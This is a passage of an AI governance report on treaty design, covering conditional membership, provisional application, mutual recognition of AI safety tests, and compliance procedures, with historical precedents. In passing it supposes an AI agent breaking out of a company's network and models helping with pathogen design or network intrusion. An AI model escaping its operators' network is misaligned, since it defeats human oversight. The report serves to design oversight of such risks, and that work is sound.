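A treaty could sensibly give a conditional member whatever helps it comply early on, and hold back anything it could misuse or keep if it fails to meet the conditions. Votes on compute thresholds should be held back, because a state that struggles to meet a limit has a reason to vote for a looser one. Votes on the budget or on training for inspectors carry less risk. The state should admit inspectors from its first day, but it could wait to send its own officials on inspections abroad, where they would learn what inspectors look for.

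Safety information also varies in how risky it is to share. A warning that an AI agent has broken out of a company's network is most useful if every member gets it within hours. But a full account of how testers got a model to help design a pathogen is dangerous in itself, and a state with poor information security could leak it.

The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wrote the US–China draft, suggests attracting new parties with access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial uses, and with technical help and cost-sharing for poorer countries. A cautiously designed treaty would offer rented computing time first, because the host can cut it off in minutes. A state keeps any chips it has received, though they wear out and become obsolete. Copies of a model's weights (its learned parameters) should be offered last, because nobody can recall them.

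Conditional membership also needs a time limit and a rule for what happens when the time runs out. The state could lose its membership, get an extension, stay a conditional member or become a full member regardless of its progress, and there are precedents for all four.

### Provisional application

The closest legal form to conditional membership is provisional application. Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows states to apply all or part of a treaty before it enters into force for them, if the treaty provides for this or the negotiating states otherwise agree. The International Law Commission's *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties* (2021), a non-binding summary of the law by a UN body of legal experts, explains that duties applied this way are legally binding. A state that breaks them is responsible for the breach and can't use its domestic law as an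 excuse.

These duties can be expensive. Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty in 1994 and applied it provisionally but never ratified it. In 2014 a tribunal in The Hague ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion under that treaty to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos. Russia fought the award in the Dutch courts for years, relying partly on a clause that limited provisional application to what was consistent with each state's own laws. Many treaties contain a similar limit. If an AI treaty included one, a state might accept inspections on paper while its law on private premises kept the inspectors out.

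A state can apply part of a treaty before the treaty enters into force for it. The International Law Commission cites the Arms Trade Treaty, which lets a state declare that it will provisionally apply only the two articles on prohibited and risky arms exports. The International Cocoa Agreement of 2001 calls a government that applies it provisionally a "provisional Member".

Provisional application usually covers the period before a state's own parliament approves the treaty, whereas conditional membership lasts until the other members are satisfied, and Article 25 has no test for that. Provisional application is also easy to end. Unless the treaty provides otherwise, a state need only notify the others that it doesn't intend to become a party, while Scher and colleagues would require a party to give twelve months' notice. An AI treaty could therefore use provisional application for applicants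 but require them to ratify before they received anything valuable.

#### Provisional members of the Seabed Authority

The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining of the deep ocean floor, has tried provisional membership with a deadline. The UN General Assembly's *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994) let states be members of the Authority before they ratified, if they were applying the agreement provisionally. They had the same rights and duties as other members, including the right to sponsor exploration and the duty to pay contributions. This status ran until 16 November 1996, but the Authority's Council could extend it by up to two years if satisfied that the state was trying in good faith to ratify. In a letter to the Authority, Chile asked for the full two years, and it ratified in 1997.

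By August 1998 the Authority had 138 members, 11 of them provisional. The International Seabed Authority (1998) reported that these 11 owed nearly a third of that year's budget and that nine of them, including the United States, had paid nothing towards it. The agreement required the Authority to end the membership of any provisional member that didn't pay, but the Authority still counted all nine as members. It would probably have struggled to expel the United States, which alone owed a quarter of the budget.

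The final deadline prompted some governments to act, and Nepal, Belgium and Poland ratified in the two weeks before it. The other eight lost their membership, and Canada didn't ratify until 2003. Browne (2006), in *The Law of the Sea Convention and U.S. Policy*, records that the United States lost its seats in four of the Authority's bodies and became an observer. The Clinton administration had wanted to ratify, but the Senate hadn't approved the treaty, and it still hasn't. A deadline can hurry a slow government, but it does much less to persuade a legislature that objects. The loss of membership also released the United States from its contributions and from the mining rules. An AI treaty would be seriously weakened if it lost a state with leading developers in this way.

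### Bulgaria and Romania in the EU

Bulgaria and Romania joined the EU on 1 January 2007 with full voting rights. The European Commission still found serious weaknesses in both countries' courts and anti-corruption efforts, and in Bulgaria's efforts against organised crime, so it set up a Cooperation and Verification Mechanism to monitor both countries after entry. The mechanism had no end date, but Romania's monitoring would end once it met four benchmarks, according to *Commission Decision (EU) .../… of 15.9.2023 repealing Decision 2006/928/EC* (2023).

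In January 2017 the Commission listed twelve remaining steps and expected to close the case once Romania had taken them. Romania undid some of its reforms between 2017 and 2019, and the Commission added eight more steps in November 2018. In November 2022 it found that Romania had met all the benchmarks, and it closed the mechanism for both countries on 15 September 2023, more than sixteen years after they joined. If the monitoring had ended automatically after ten years, it would have stopped just before Romania's backsliding began, though continuing it didn't prevent the backsliding.

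The EU's leverage over Bulgaria and Romania after they joined came mainly from benefits it hadn't yet granted. For the first three years it could have suspended their access to parts of the single market or stopped recognising their court judgments, but it never did. It was more willing to withhold money, and Bulgaria permanently lost about €220 million in 2008 because of poor controls on EU funds.

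The largest benefit the EU withheld was entry into the Schengen area, within which people normally travel without border checks. EU evaluators found both countries technically ready in 2011, but every state already in the area had to consent. The Netherlands cited the monitoring as one reason for its veto on Bulgaria, according to BNT's *European Commission formally closes the Cooperation and Verification Mechanism for Bulgaria* (2023). Austria blocked both countries in December 2022 over irregular migration, which wasn't among the benchmarks. Checks at air and sea borders ended on 31 March 2024 and checks at land borders on 1 January 2025, eighteen years after the two countries joined the EU. The delay kept up pressure for reform, but it also allowed individual governments to demand things unrelated to the courts or corruption.

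### China's terms in the WTO

China joined the WTO on 11 December 2001 as a full member with a vote, but on terms that gave other members temporary protection against its exports. Under China's accession protocol, if imports of a Chinese product rose fast enough to disrupt a member's own producers, that member had to consult China and could restrict the product if they hadn't agreed within 60 days. This safeguard lasted twelve years. For fifteen years, a member investigating whether Chinese firms were selling abroad at unfairly low prices could also disregard prices in China, unless the firms showed that they operated under market conditions.

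The United States used the safeguard in 2009 to put tariffs on Chinese tyres, starting at 35% and falling over three years. China challenged the tariffs and lost. Charnovitz and Hoekman (2013), in *US–Tyres*, note that this was the first WTO dispute in which a state successfully defended itself by relying on an accession protocol, and the first that China lost as complainant. So a condition of entry can still be enforceable eight years later. But the trigger for this one was the volume of imports, whether or not China had broken a rule. The safeguard made China's entry more acceptable to producers elsewhere but gave China little reason to improve its compliance.

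The protocol also required a review of China's compliance every year for eight years and a final review in the tenth. WTO members could make recommendations after each review, but the review itself carried no penalty. *Monitor With No Teeth*, a study of the review's first two years, concludes that it lacked the power to enforce compliance. Members that wanted a remedy had to bring an ordinary trade dispute, as they could against any other member.

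Even the fixed dates led to an argument. The fifteen-year rule on prices expired in December 2016, but the rest of the clause had no expiry date, and the United States and the EU maintained that they could still disregard Chinese prices in some cases. China brought a case against the EU and then let it lapse without a ruling.

### The grace period in the Montreal Protocol

Article 5 of the Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to meet its limits on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. A country qualified only if it consumed less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year of the main controlled chemicals, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then common in refrigerators. Rich countries had to stop nearly all consumption of CFCs by 1996. Developing countries had to freeze theirs in 1999, halve it by 2005, cut it by 85% by 2007 and end it by 2010.

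Despite the extra time, China and India, the largest developing countries, stayed out until the parties agreed in 1990 to create a fund to pay for the switch to other chemicals. They joined in 1991 and 1992. Under the amended Article 5, a developing country that can't comply because it hasn't received the money or technology can notify the secretariat. The parties must then consider its case before anyone starts proceedings against it. Every UN member state eventually joined, and the developing countries largely met the 2010 deadline.

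A treaty couldn't apply this grace period directly to a compute cap. Damage to the ozone layer depends on total emissions over decades, so a late start by countries that used few CFCs did relatively little harm. A single prohibited training run could do the damage an AI treaty is meant to prevent, and there would be time for many of them in ten years. Extra time makes more sense for duties that take years to fulfil, like staffing an AI safety institute, as long as the cap applies from the start.

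### Candidates for EU membership

A candidate for EU membership negotiates 33 policy areas, called chapters, in six groups. The EU sets benchmarks for many of them and checks whether the candidate's courts and agencies apply its new laws. Under rules from 2020, the EU can reopen a closed chapter or halt the talks if a candidate reverses its reforms. Georgia became a candidate in December 2023, but EU leaders said in June 2024 that its progress had stopped, after its parliament passed a law on foreign influence that they considered incompatible with EU values.

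Candidates can also get some benefits before they join. Albania and Montenegro joined the EU's system for cheap euro payments in November 2024, while they were still negotiating membership. Voters see that reform brings benefits, and the EU can grant these benefits before the candidate has a vote or a veto.

### Tests, dates and thresholds

The EU seems to have concluded that it should check more before a state joins. Croatia joined in 2013 without special monitoring, after the EU had demanded a record of actual corruption cases during the negotiations. Members have the most leverage before entry, but an AI treaty that made every state wait until it had a complete record would leave those states' developers unrestrained for years. Members could check the few most important requirements before entry, such as the legal power to stop a training run, and check those that take longer afterwards.

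A fixed end date is simple and hard for members to manipulate, but it arrives whether or not the state has changed, as it was always going to for China's special terms. A test measures what the members care about, but someone has to judge the result, and Romania waited sixteen years for a final verdict. The two work better together, so a treaty could require a test for promotion and set a date by which the assessors must hold it and the members must act on the result.

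With several small thresholds, a state earns something at each stage, and if it fails one, it misses only the next benefit. But more thresholds also mean more decisions. In EU accession talks, any member can object at 39 points, when each of six groups of chapters is opened and when each of 33 chapters is closed, not counting the interim benchmarks. The Montreal Protocol avoided this by writing the steps into the treaty, so that each took effect without another vote. Drafters of an AI treaty could do the same with two or three thresholds that the assessors can measure.

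### Objections to a conditional status

#### Endless candidacy

A candidate's accession can stall for years. Turkey became a candidate for the EU in 1999 and began negotiations in 2005, but the talks have been frozen since 2018. North Macedonia became a candidate in 2005 and changed its name to satisfy Greece. France and Bulgaria then raised objections, and by the end of 2024 it still hadn't opened any negotiating chapters. A government in this position has little reason to continue reforms that its voters dislike.

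Much of the delay comes from rules that require everyone to agree, but a treaty can instead treat a proposal as approved unless enough members object. Under the UN General Assembly's seabed agreement, when an expert commission recommends a mining plan, the Council can reject it only by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority in each of its groups of states. If the Council doesn't decide within the deadline, normally 60 days, the plan counts as approved. No organisation discussed here moves members to full status this way, but an AI treaty could make a state that passed its test a full member unless a large majority objected. The US and China would probably resist a rule that removed their veto, though they might accept it for states without large chip clusters, a group that includes most states.

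#### Lost leverage

Romania backslid ten years after joining the EU, when it already had its vote and its EU funds. The natural response is to withhold one large benefit after entry, but the delay in admitting Romania to Schengen suggests that existing members will be tempted to use that benefit as leverage in other disputes.

Benefits that need regular renewal would be safer. If a provisional member of the Seabed Authority lost its status without ratifying, any exploration contract it had sponsored ended, so it couldn't keep the contract after giving up its duties. Access to computing time would be easy to cut off in the same way. Even chips give the supplier some lasting leverage because, as the MIRI Technical Governance Team points out, a country's stock of them loses value unless it can buy new ones. That leverage fades if the country learns to make its own, so the supplier would have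 less of it over China than over, say, Brazil.

#### A two-class order

Most poorer states have no AI safety institute and would start as conditional members, so they may see that status as a permanent second class. India has refused to join the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty partly because the treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to everyone else.

However, poorer states have accepted some treaties with two classes. In the Montreal Protocol they pressed for separate treatment because it brought later deadlines and money. They also kept their votes. Tightening the limits by a vote requires a two-thirds majority overall, plus a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The two groups also have equal numbers on the committee that runs the protocol's fund. Rich states can be in the lower class too, as Canada, Switzerland and the US were when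 they were provisional members of the Seabed Authority. An AI treaty would be easier to defend if its founders took the same test as everybody else and became conditional members if they failed.

### An illustration for an AI treaty

The table below is this report's own illustration, and its time limits are guesses. An applicant has signed the treaty and applies part of it provisionally, while a conditional member has ratified it.

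| | Applicant | Conditional member | Full member | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on training | Applies them provisionally | Must obey them | Must obey them | Arms Trade Treaty |
| Chips and inspections | Submits a register and admits assessors | Admits inspectors, also at short notice | Same | Nuclear safeguards, but starting before entry |
| Testing institute | Submits a plan and budget | Has three years to build one; other members' institutes test its models meanwhile | Must have one that passes the entry test | Montreal Protocol grace period |
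| Money and training | Gets help with drafting laws | Gets help with staff and equipment | Pays in according to its income | Montreal Protocol fund |
| Votes | Attends without a vote | Votes on the budget and training | Votes on everything, including thresholds | EU for the applicant; none for the split vote |
| Safety information | Incident warnings | Also test methods | Also detailed results on dangerous abilities | Schengen entry in stages |
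| Computing power | None | Rented time, renewed every three months | Can also buy chips | Seabed exploration contracts |
| Progress review | One report before entry | Yearly, against fixed tests | Ordinary verification | Monitoring of Bulgaria and Romania |
| Time limit | Two years | Three years, plus up to two for good-faith efforts | None | Seabed Authority |
| If time runs out | Application lapses | Votes and computing time stop, but duties continue | Not applicable | None |

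The table's rules on training and inspections change least between stages because they protect the other members, and a secret training run is no safer because the state running it lacks money or staff. States get extra time only for the institute. For safety information and computing power, the table follows the EU's practice of opening Schengen in steps, except that each step would depend on passing a test instead of a unanimous vote.

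There is no good precedent for letting conditional members vote on some matters but not others. Bulgaria and Romania attended EU meetings as observers before they joined, which supports making applicants observers. But developing countries under the Montreal Protocol and provisional members of the International Seabed Authority had full votes, and poorer states might well insist on the same. The treaty could then let conditional members vote on everything, but require a separate majority of full members to loosen a compute threshold.

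The last line deliberately differs from the Seabed Authority's approach. A conditional member that missed its deadline would lose the benefits but remain a party, so inspectors could still visit its data centres. It could then give notice of withdrawal, but its duties would continue until the notice period ended.

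## Recognising another state's rules and tests as equivalent

A conditional member with no testing institute has to rely on other members' tests. Even full members won't want ten institutes to test the same model one after another, because at six weeks each that would take more than a year, and each extra tester is another place the model could be stolen from. Members can avoid this by recognising each other's work, which means acting on it as if it were their own. Among the published AI treaty proposals, only the certification scheme from Trager and colleagues includes a form of recognition, in which certificates give access to other states' markets. Detailed rules for recognition exist in IT security, chemical safety and data protection.

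### What a state can recognise

Suppose Japan's AI safety institute has tested a model, and Canada must decide whether to let its companies use it. Canada could accept that the institute is competent but ask it to run a different test. It could accept the institute's result and compare it with Canadian limits. It could also accept Japan's rules as a whole, so that any model lawful in Japan is lawful in Canada and Canadian officials never look at the result. Canada gives up more of its own judgement in each successive row of this table.

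| What the state accepts | What it still decides | Existing example |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory's competence | Which tests to require and what the results mean | Laboratory accreditation networks |
| Test data | Whether the product is safe enough | OECD Mutual Acceptance of Data |
| A certificate | Whether the certified product suits its needs | Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement |
| A whole body of rules | Whether those rules still protect people as well as its own | EU data-adequacy decisions |

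A state can recognise another's rules and tests as equivalent even when their rules differ. Two states with identical laws may still repeat each other's tests because neither trusts the other's inspectors. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) uses the broader term "regulatory interoperability" for deliberate overlap between rules, as when several countries write the same technical standard into their laws. Such overlap makes recognition easier because states don't have to compare different methods, but someone still has to check that both states apply the standard.

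When two states' rules differ, one state can find the other's rules equivalent, meaning that they achieve the same level of protection. It can do this alone, whereas mutual recognition requires an agreement in which both sides accept something.

### The Common Criteria arrangement

The Common Criteria are a shared method for evaluating the security of IT products such as firewalls and encrypted drives. A licensed laboratory evaluates the product, and a national certification body checks the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, the other members accept that certificate without a new evaluation. The members are government agencies, and the arrangement is not legally binding.

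The Common Criteria arrangement has two kinds of member. "Authorising" members can issue certificates that the others accept, while "consuming" members only accept them and need no testing capability of their own. Common Criteria lists 18 of each. According to its *News and Events*, 18 of the 30 members in January 2019 were already authorising members. By August 2025 there were 36 members, so all the net growth was in consuming membership, which is less demanding.

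A consuming member can apply to become an authorising member. Poland joined as a consuming member in December 2018 and changed status in February 2023. The arrangement's managers had worried about states that moved up too quickly, and the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement's *Time criteria required to transfer from a Certificate Consuming Participant* (2006) records a proposal for a minimum period between the two statuses.

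#### The observed trial

Before promotion, experts from other members watch the applicant's certification body at work. The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement's *Conducting Shadow Certifications* (2020) sets out the steps:

1. The applicant writes to the Management Committee, which represents all the members, and agrees to pay the assessors' costs even if it fails.
2. It offers at least two product evaluations that it has finished or nearly finished, and the assessors select one to study closely.
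3. A team of at least two experts, each with two or more years' experience as a certifier, starts reading the applicant's procedures about four weeks before the visit.
4. The team spends up to two weeks on site. It interviews staff, reads their comments on the laboratory's reports, and checks whether they spotted problems and followed their own procedures.
5. The applicant has six months to correct whatever the team finds.
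6. The Management Committee votes on the application.

The team tests the supervisor, as the aviation audits do, but does so before the state receives the right it has applied for. It doesn't redo the laboratory's work, which a separate accreditation standard covers. An AI treaty could use almost the same procedure to decide which institutes may issue test results that bind other members.

The main weakness is in the second step, where the applicant chooses which evaluations to offer and will offer its best ones. Assessors of an AI institute could instead pick from a full list of its past tests, including those it abandoned. The applicant can also give the assessors edited copies of documents it is not allowed to share in full. This would happen often with AI, since test reports on dangerous abilities are sensitive.

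The May 2000 version of the *Arrangement on the Recognition of Common Criteria Certificates* (Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, 2000) provides for authorising members to be reassessed too, with a new assessment of each certification body at least every five years, though it calls these assessments voluntary.

#### The cap on assurance

The Common Criteria have seven levels of assurance. At level 1, the laboratory mostly checks that the product works as its documents claim, and at level 7 the developer must support the design with mathematical proofs. The 2000 agreement covered levels 1 to 4, but members later lowered the cap. They now treat a certificate at level 3 or above as level 2, unless the product meets a "collaborative protection profile" (Common Criteria, *Certified Products*). This is a detailed set of requirements that experts from several countries have written for one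 type of product, such as network devices.

The cap makes sense because higher levels rely more on the evaluator's own judgement, which other countries can't easily check. A smaller European agreement, SOG-IS, accepted certificates up to level 4 in general and up to level 7 for smart cards, a field in which its members had worked together for years. Members of an AI treaty could similarly accept the results of simple automated tests from any authorised institute, but accept a finding about hacking or biological weapons only if the institute had followed a protocol that the members had written together.

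#### Refusing and stepping down

Members don't have to accept every certificate. Under the 2000 text, a government may refuse a certificate for systems that hold classified information. If two members disagree about the quality of certain certificates and talks fail, either can stop accepting them and notify the committee. The member whose certificates are no longer accepted loses recognition for some of its work but isn't suspended, so it keeps its place on the committee.

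Two members have voluntarily given up authorising status. Britain did so in 2019 because few British buyers or developers wanted certificates and its cyber security agency thought evaluating single products was becoming less relevant. New Zealand followed in 2021. Both stayed on as consuming members, according to Common Criteria. An AI treaty would benefit from the same option, because a government that can no longer afford a good institute might otherwise keep a bad one running to protect its status.

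### Chemical safety data

In the 1970s US regulators found that Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, a large contractor, had fabricated some of the animal studies used to approve chemicals and drugs. The regulators responded with rules called Good Laboratory Practice, which govern how a laboratory plans a study, records it and keeps the raw data. In 1981 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, built an international system on these rules. Each member must accept another member's safety data if the laboratory followed both Good Laboratory Practice and the OECD's guidelines for that kind of test.

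Government inspectors check the laboratories in their own country. A regulator abroad that doubts a particular study can ask them to audit it.

Members have to accept each other's test data, but each can draw its own conclusions from it. The EU, for example, stopped approving the weedkiller atrazine in 2003 because it contaminated groundwater, while American farmers still use it. Governments find this kind of recognition easier to accept because they keep the final decision. Even so, the OECD estimated in 2019 that governments and companies saved more than €309 million a year by not repeating tests.

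Countries outside the OECD can join its Mutual Acceptance of Data system in two stages. A provisional member must accept other countries' data at once, but they need not accept its data until a team has evaluated its inspectors. India completed the second stage in 2011. Under the Common Criteria arrangement, a state likewise accepts other members' results before issuing its own.

AI testers have little that resembles the OECD's test guidelines, which experts take years to agree on. Experts can take that long because a chemical doesn't change, so a rat study from 2010 still describes the same molecule. AI testers could adopt the OECD's rules on laboratory practice more quickly. An institute could keep a fixed copy of the model it tested, archive every transcript and have somebody outside the testing team check the records. If members agreed on these practices, they could at least read each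 other's evidence before they agreed on which tests to run.

### Data adequacy and the two annulments

EU law restricts the transfer of personal data to other countries, but the European Commission can lift most of the restrictions for a country by finding that it protects data adequately. The Commission studies the country's laws, its regulator and the remedies open to individuals. The EU's data protection authorities then give an opinion, and the member states vote. The Commission reviews its decision at least every four years.

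This is recognition of a whole body of rules, and it can be fragile, as the case of the United States shows. In 2000 the Commission approved Safe Harbour, an arrangement under which American companies promised to follow certain privacy principles and a US agency could punish them if they didn't. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained that Facebook's transfers exposed his data to this surveillance, and in October 2015 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the Commission's approval. The Court held that a foreign country's protection must be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. It objected that American authorities had general access to the content of people's communications and that Europeans had no legal remedy.

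The Commission approved a replacement in July 2016, the Privacy Shield, which added an ombudsperson in the US State Department to handle complaints. The Court struck this down too, in July 2020, because the surveillance programmes still went beyond what was strictly necessary and the ombudsperson couldn't give binding orders to the intelligence agencies. More than 5,000 companies had signed up, and the Court gave them no grace period. The Commission approved a third arrangement in July 2023. The EU's General Court upheld it in September 2025, and the challenger appealed.

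Both arrangements failed because of surveillance law, although their rules covered what companies did with data. Something similar could easily happen with AI. A state might have excellent rules on model testing and also a secrecy law that lets its defence ministry exempt any developer. Anyone assessing equivalence would have to read the secrecy law as well as the testing rules.

The annulments also show the value of an independent court. The Commission had strong commercial and diplomatic reasons to keep data flowing to the US, and it twice approved arrangements that the Court found inadequate. But a treaty that lets a court cancel recognition needs a rule for what happens afterwards. For example, models already in use could stay in use for 90 days while the importing state tested them, unless the court found an immediate danger.

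### What exists for AI

Article 39 of the EU's AI Act allows testing bodies in another country to do the work of EU-approved ones if that country has an agreement with the EU and the bodies meet the Act's requirements or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. *Recital 127* in the Act's preamble links this to the EU's commitments under world trade rules and calls for the European Commission to pursue such agreements actively. The EU has similar agreements for other products with countries including Japan and Australia, but doesn't appear to have one for AI.

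Even a new agreement would not cover general-purpose models, which a treaty on advanced AI would mostly be about. Article 39 is in the part of the Act on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. General-purpose models come under a separate chapter that does not provide for certification by outside bodies, and the Commission's AI Office can evaluate these models itself.

California's 2025 frontier AI law, S.B. 53, has an equivalence clause, though it covers only incident reporting and only federal rules. State officials can designate a federal law or guidance document as equivalent if its rules on reporting serious incidents are at least as strict as California's, and a frontier developer can then follow those rules instead.

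AI safety institutes have agreements to cooperate, but these don't oblige anyone to accept another institute's test results. The US and Britain signed a memorandum in April 2024 and jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI later that year. As far as public records show, no state has formally agreed to accept another's test of a frontier model in place of its own.

Governments may soon have a practical reason to recognise another state's tests as equivalent. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that on 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export control directive that blocked non-US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. While an order like that applies, foreign institutes can't test the models themselves, so they have to rely on American results or go without any.

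Accreditation networks could handle the lowest level of recognition, which is accepting that another state's laboratories are competent. National accreditation bodies check laboratories against a common standard, ISO/IEC 17025, and also assess one another, so a laboratory accredited in Brazil counts as competent in Germany. Accredited firms also certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management. This certificate shows that a company has procedures for managing AI, but not whether its models can help somebody make a weapon.

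### Where national rules diverge

Recognition is easiest where states have chosen similar duties. CSIS compared nine frameworks for frontier AI up to June 2026: six bills from US states, the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, companies' Seoul commitments, and a proposal from Anthropic. Under all nine, developers are to write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, and assess and reduce risks. The frameworks differ much more on which models and harms they cover and on whether outsiders must test the models.

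| | California, S.B. 53 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^26 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission can add smaller models |
| Harms | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Also disrupted infrastructure, violations of rights and environmental harm |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
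| Outside evaluation | Optional, but developers disclose whether they used it | Not required by the Act; the voluntary Code generally expects it |

A developer that trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP has duties in the EU but none under California's law, so there would be no Californian paperwork for the EU to accept. Rules also differ among American states. Illinois requires third-party evaluation, and New York requires incident reports within 72 hours.

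Most countries have even less to compare. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU, for provisions on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. It recorded confirmed gaps as well as rules. Sixteen jurisdictions cover at least three of these areas, but only five have more than one provision in every area. Only 22% of the provisions are in binding law, and three-quarters of the binding instruments don't define general-purpose AI.

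Their most important finding for recognition is that no jurisdiction in the sample outside the EU places a binding duty of evaluation on model developers. Judging equivalence means comparing two duties, so there is nothing yet to compare. Almost all the evaluation bodies in the sample also lack the power to act on their results. Other states could still use those results as data, as chemical regulators do, but not as certificates backed by a regulator.

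Prohibitions differ in what they cover as well as in how strict they are. Schwab and colleagues found that prohibitions address what somebody does with an AI system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. A state that bans the use of AI to build a weapon and a state that bans models able to help build one may have the same aim. But the first state can act only once somebody tries to use AI this way, so the second could reasonably refuse to call their rules equivalent.

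The World Internet Conference's assessment of 24 countries found that joint exercises and the cross-border exchange of risk information were among the most evident gaps. It recommends that countries coordinate their evaluations so that others can compare and review the evidence. States would need this before they could recognise many of one another's rules or tests as equivalent.

Companies may not press governments very hard for recognition. Schwab and colleagues report an argument that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and change only the documents, which costs little compared with training. If so, recognition would save developers some paperwork. Others reply that the safety measures in the EU's Code change the model itself, and that a separate version for each market would be expensive. If they're right, developers have much more to gain from recognition and would lobby governments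 for it.

### A test before release against continuous monitoring

Suppose State A requires developers to pass a test before they release a model. State B has no such test but monitors every model in use and can order a developer to switch one off. A developer in State B wants to sell to customers in State A, so State B asks State A to recognise its rules as equivalent. No AI proposal or treaty contains a procedure for this, so the steps and figures below are only an illustration.

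The two governments first need to agree on what they are comparing. One possible measure is how long dangerous models stay in use. Suppose developers in each state finish ten models a year with a serious hidden flaw. State A's test catches eight, and the other two stay in use for an average of 200 days before anybody notices, for a total of 400 model-days of exposure. State B allows all ten to be released but finds each flaw after 20 days, for a total of 200 model-days, so it protects people better by this measure.

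If c is the share of flaws that State A's test catches, T the number of days a missed flaw survives there, and t the number of days a flaw survives in State B, the two systems give equal protection when

t = (1 − c) × T

With these figures, t is 0.2 × 200 = 40 days, so State B's monitoring passes if it finds flaws within 40 days on average.

That calculation assumes the harm grows steadily with time, as it might with a model that helps people commit fraud. It is wrong for irreversible harm that can happen on the first day. If a model can give usable instructions for a pathogen, the number of such models that reach the public matters more than how long they stay available, and State B releases five times as many. Monitoring also fails completely when a developer publishes a model's weights, because State B can't switch off copies on other people's computers.

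Next, each state has to prove its figures. State A could have outside experts plant hidden flaws in a set of models and count how many its institute finds. State B could let outside experts misuse models without warning and record how long its monitors take to notice and act. Both should open their incident records, but a clean record is limited evidence. If State B has monitored 30 models without a serious incident, the true rate of serious incidents could still be almost 10% per model, since even at that rate 30 models would have about a 5% chance of producing none.

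The last question is who judges whether rules and tests are equivalent. One answer comes from world trade rules on food safety, under which the importing country chooses its level of protection and the exporting country has to show objectively that its own measures achieve it. This works for meat, because a country that refuses an unsafe shipment is mostly safe from it. It works less well for AI, because criminals in State B could use a flawed model to attack hospitals in State A even if State A had banned the model from its own market.

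The judgement is therefore better split between a panel of experts, the treaty's council and State A. The panel, drawn from several members, could measure c, T and t. The council could set a minimum that applies to every member's releases, whatever the market, and State A could decide whether to set a higher standard for models sold to its own public. In this case State A might accept State B's monitoring for models that run only on the developer's servers and pose mainly reversible risks. It would still want a test before release for models with published weights and for any model that might help with biological weapons.

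### Tests that go out of date

A Common Criteria certificate stays on the recognised list for five years. The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement's *Certificate Validity* (2021) explains that this is an administrative period for listing products and keeping records, and does not guarantee that a product can still resist attack. Five years would be far too long for an AI model, because developers update models every few months. Even an unchanged model can become more dangerous as users find better ways to draw out abilities that the first testers missed.

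A treaty could make each test result apply only to one version of a model and the tools it had during the test. The result would lapse after, say, six months, or earlier if the developer made a substantial change or another member showed that the model could do something the test had missed. Frequent retesting is expensive, but it makes recognition more valuable, because without recognition ten members would each have to repeat the tests twice a year.

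Findings about rules go out of date too. Switzerland and the EU had long accepted each other's medical device certificates. When new EU rules took effect in May 2021, the EU declined to update the agreement because wider talks had broken down. Swiss manufacturers immediately had to meet the same requirements as companies from any other non-EU country. An AI treaty will change its rules much more often, so recognition should continue for a fixed period after each change while experts compare the new texts.

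### Results that depend on the tester

Competent institutes have got different scores for the same model in joint exercises, so some governments will argue that they can't rely on someone else's scores. These differences are a good reason to accept evidence that a model can do something dangerous more readily than evidence that it can't. If an institute gets a model to break into a protected network and shares the transcript with other members, the model can do it, and it hardly matters how clever the prompt was. If an institute fails to get the model to do it, the model may be safe or the testers may have been unskilled.

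Members could therefore accept a finding of danger from any institute, provided that another institute can reproduce it, and accept a finding of safety only from institutes that have passed an observed trial. Without the requirement to reproduce findings, governments might falsely claim that a rival's models are dangerous. Institutes from poorer countries would also have a role from the start, because they could report dangers before passing a trial.

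### Choosing the weakest regulator

If every member accepts every other member's approval, a developer needs only one approval and will look for the easiest. Faveri and colleagues call this venue shopping and say that preventing it is one purpose of aligning rules. The effect can be large even when all the regulators are fairly good. Suppose ten regulators each independently miss a dangerous model 10% of the time. A developer that can apply to all ten in turn has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of getting the model approved.

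Europe had this problem with medical devices, which private certifiers in any EU country could approve for the whole market. In 2012 reporters from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* made up a hip implant with the same faults as a real one that its maker had already withdrawn, and found certifiers willing to approve it. The EU then began sending joint teams from the Commission and other member states to inspect certifiers, and some certifiers lost their authorisation.

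A treaty can remove most of a developer's choice of regulator by assigning it to one, normally where it trains its models, and by making failed tests visible to all members. But a government may then be too lenient with its national champion. This is probably a bigger danger for an AI treaty than developers shopping around for a lenient regulator, because the leading developers are concentrated in two countries. A second institute from another member, chosen by lot, could repeat a small part of each test, and the treaty body could compare how often each institute passes models that later turn out to be dangerous.

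## Establishing that a member has broken the rules

Before members suspend a state, they have to establish that it broke a rule. Arms control treaties usually do this in six steps: someone reports a suspicion, the state explains itself, inspectors visit, experts assess the findings, the state replies, and a council decides. Among published AI proposals, the US–China draft from Scher and colleagues has the most detailed version of this process, in Articles X and XI. They adapted much of it from the Chemical Weapons Convention.

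### The chemical weapons procedure

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX*, a party that doubts another's compliance can ask it directly for an explanation. The other party has ten days to answer and must also explain how its answer resolves the doubt, so a bare denial isn't enough. A party that doesn't want to ask alone can go through the Executive Council, on which 41 parties sit:

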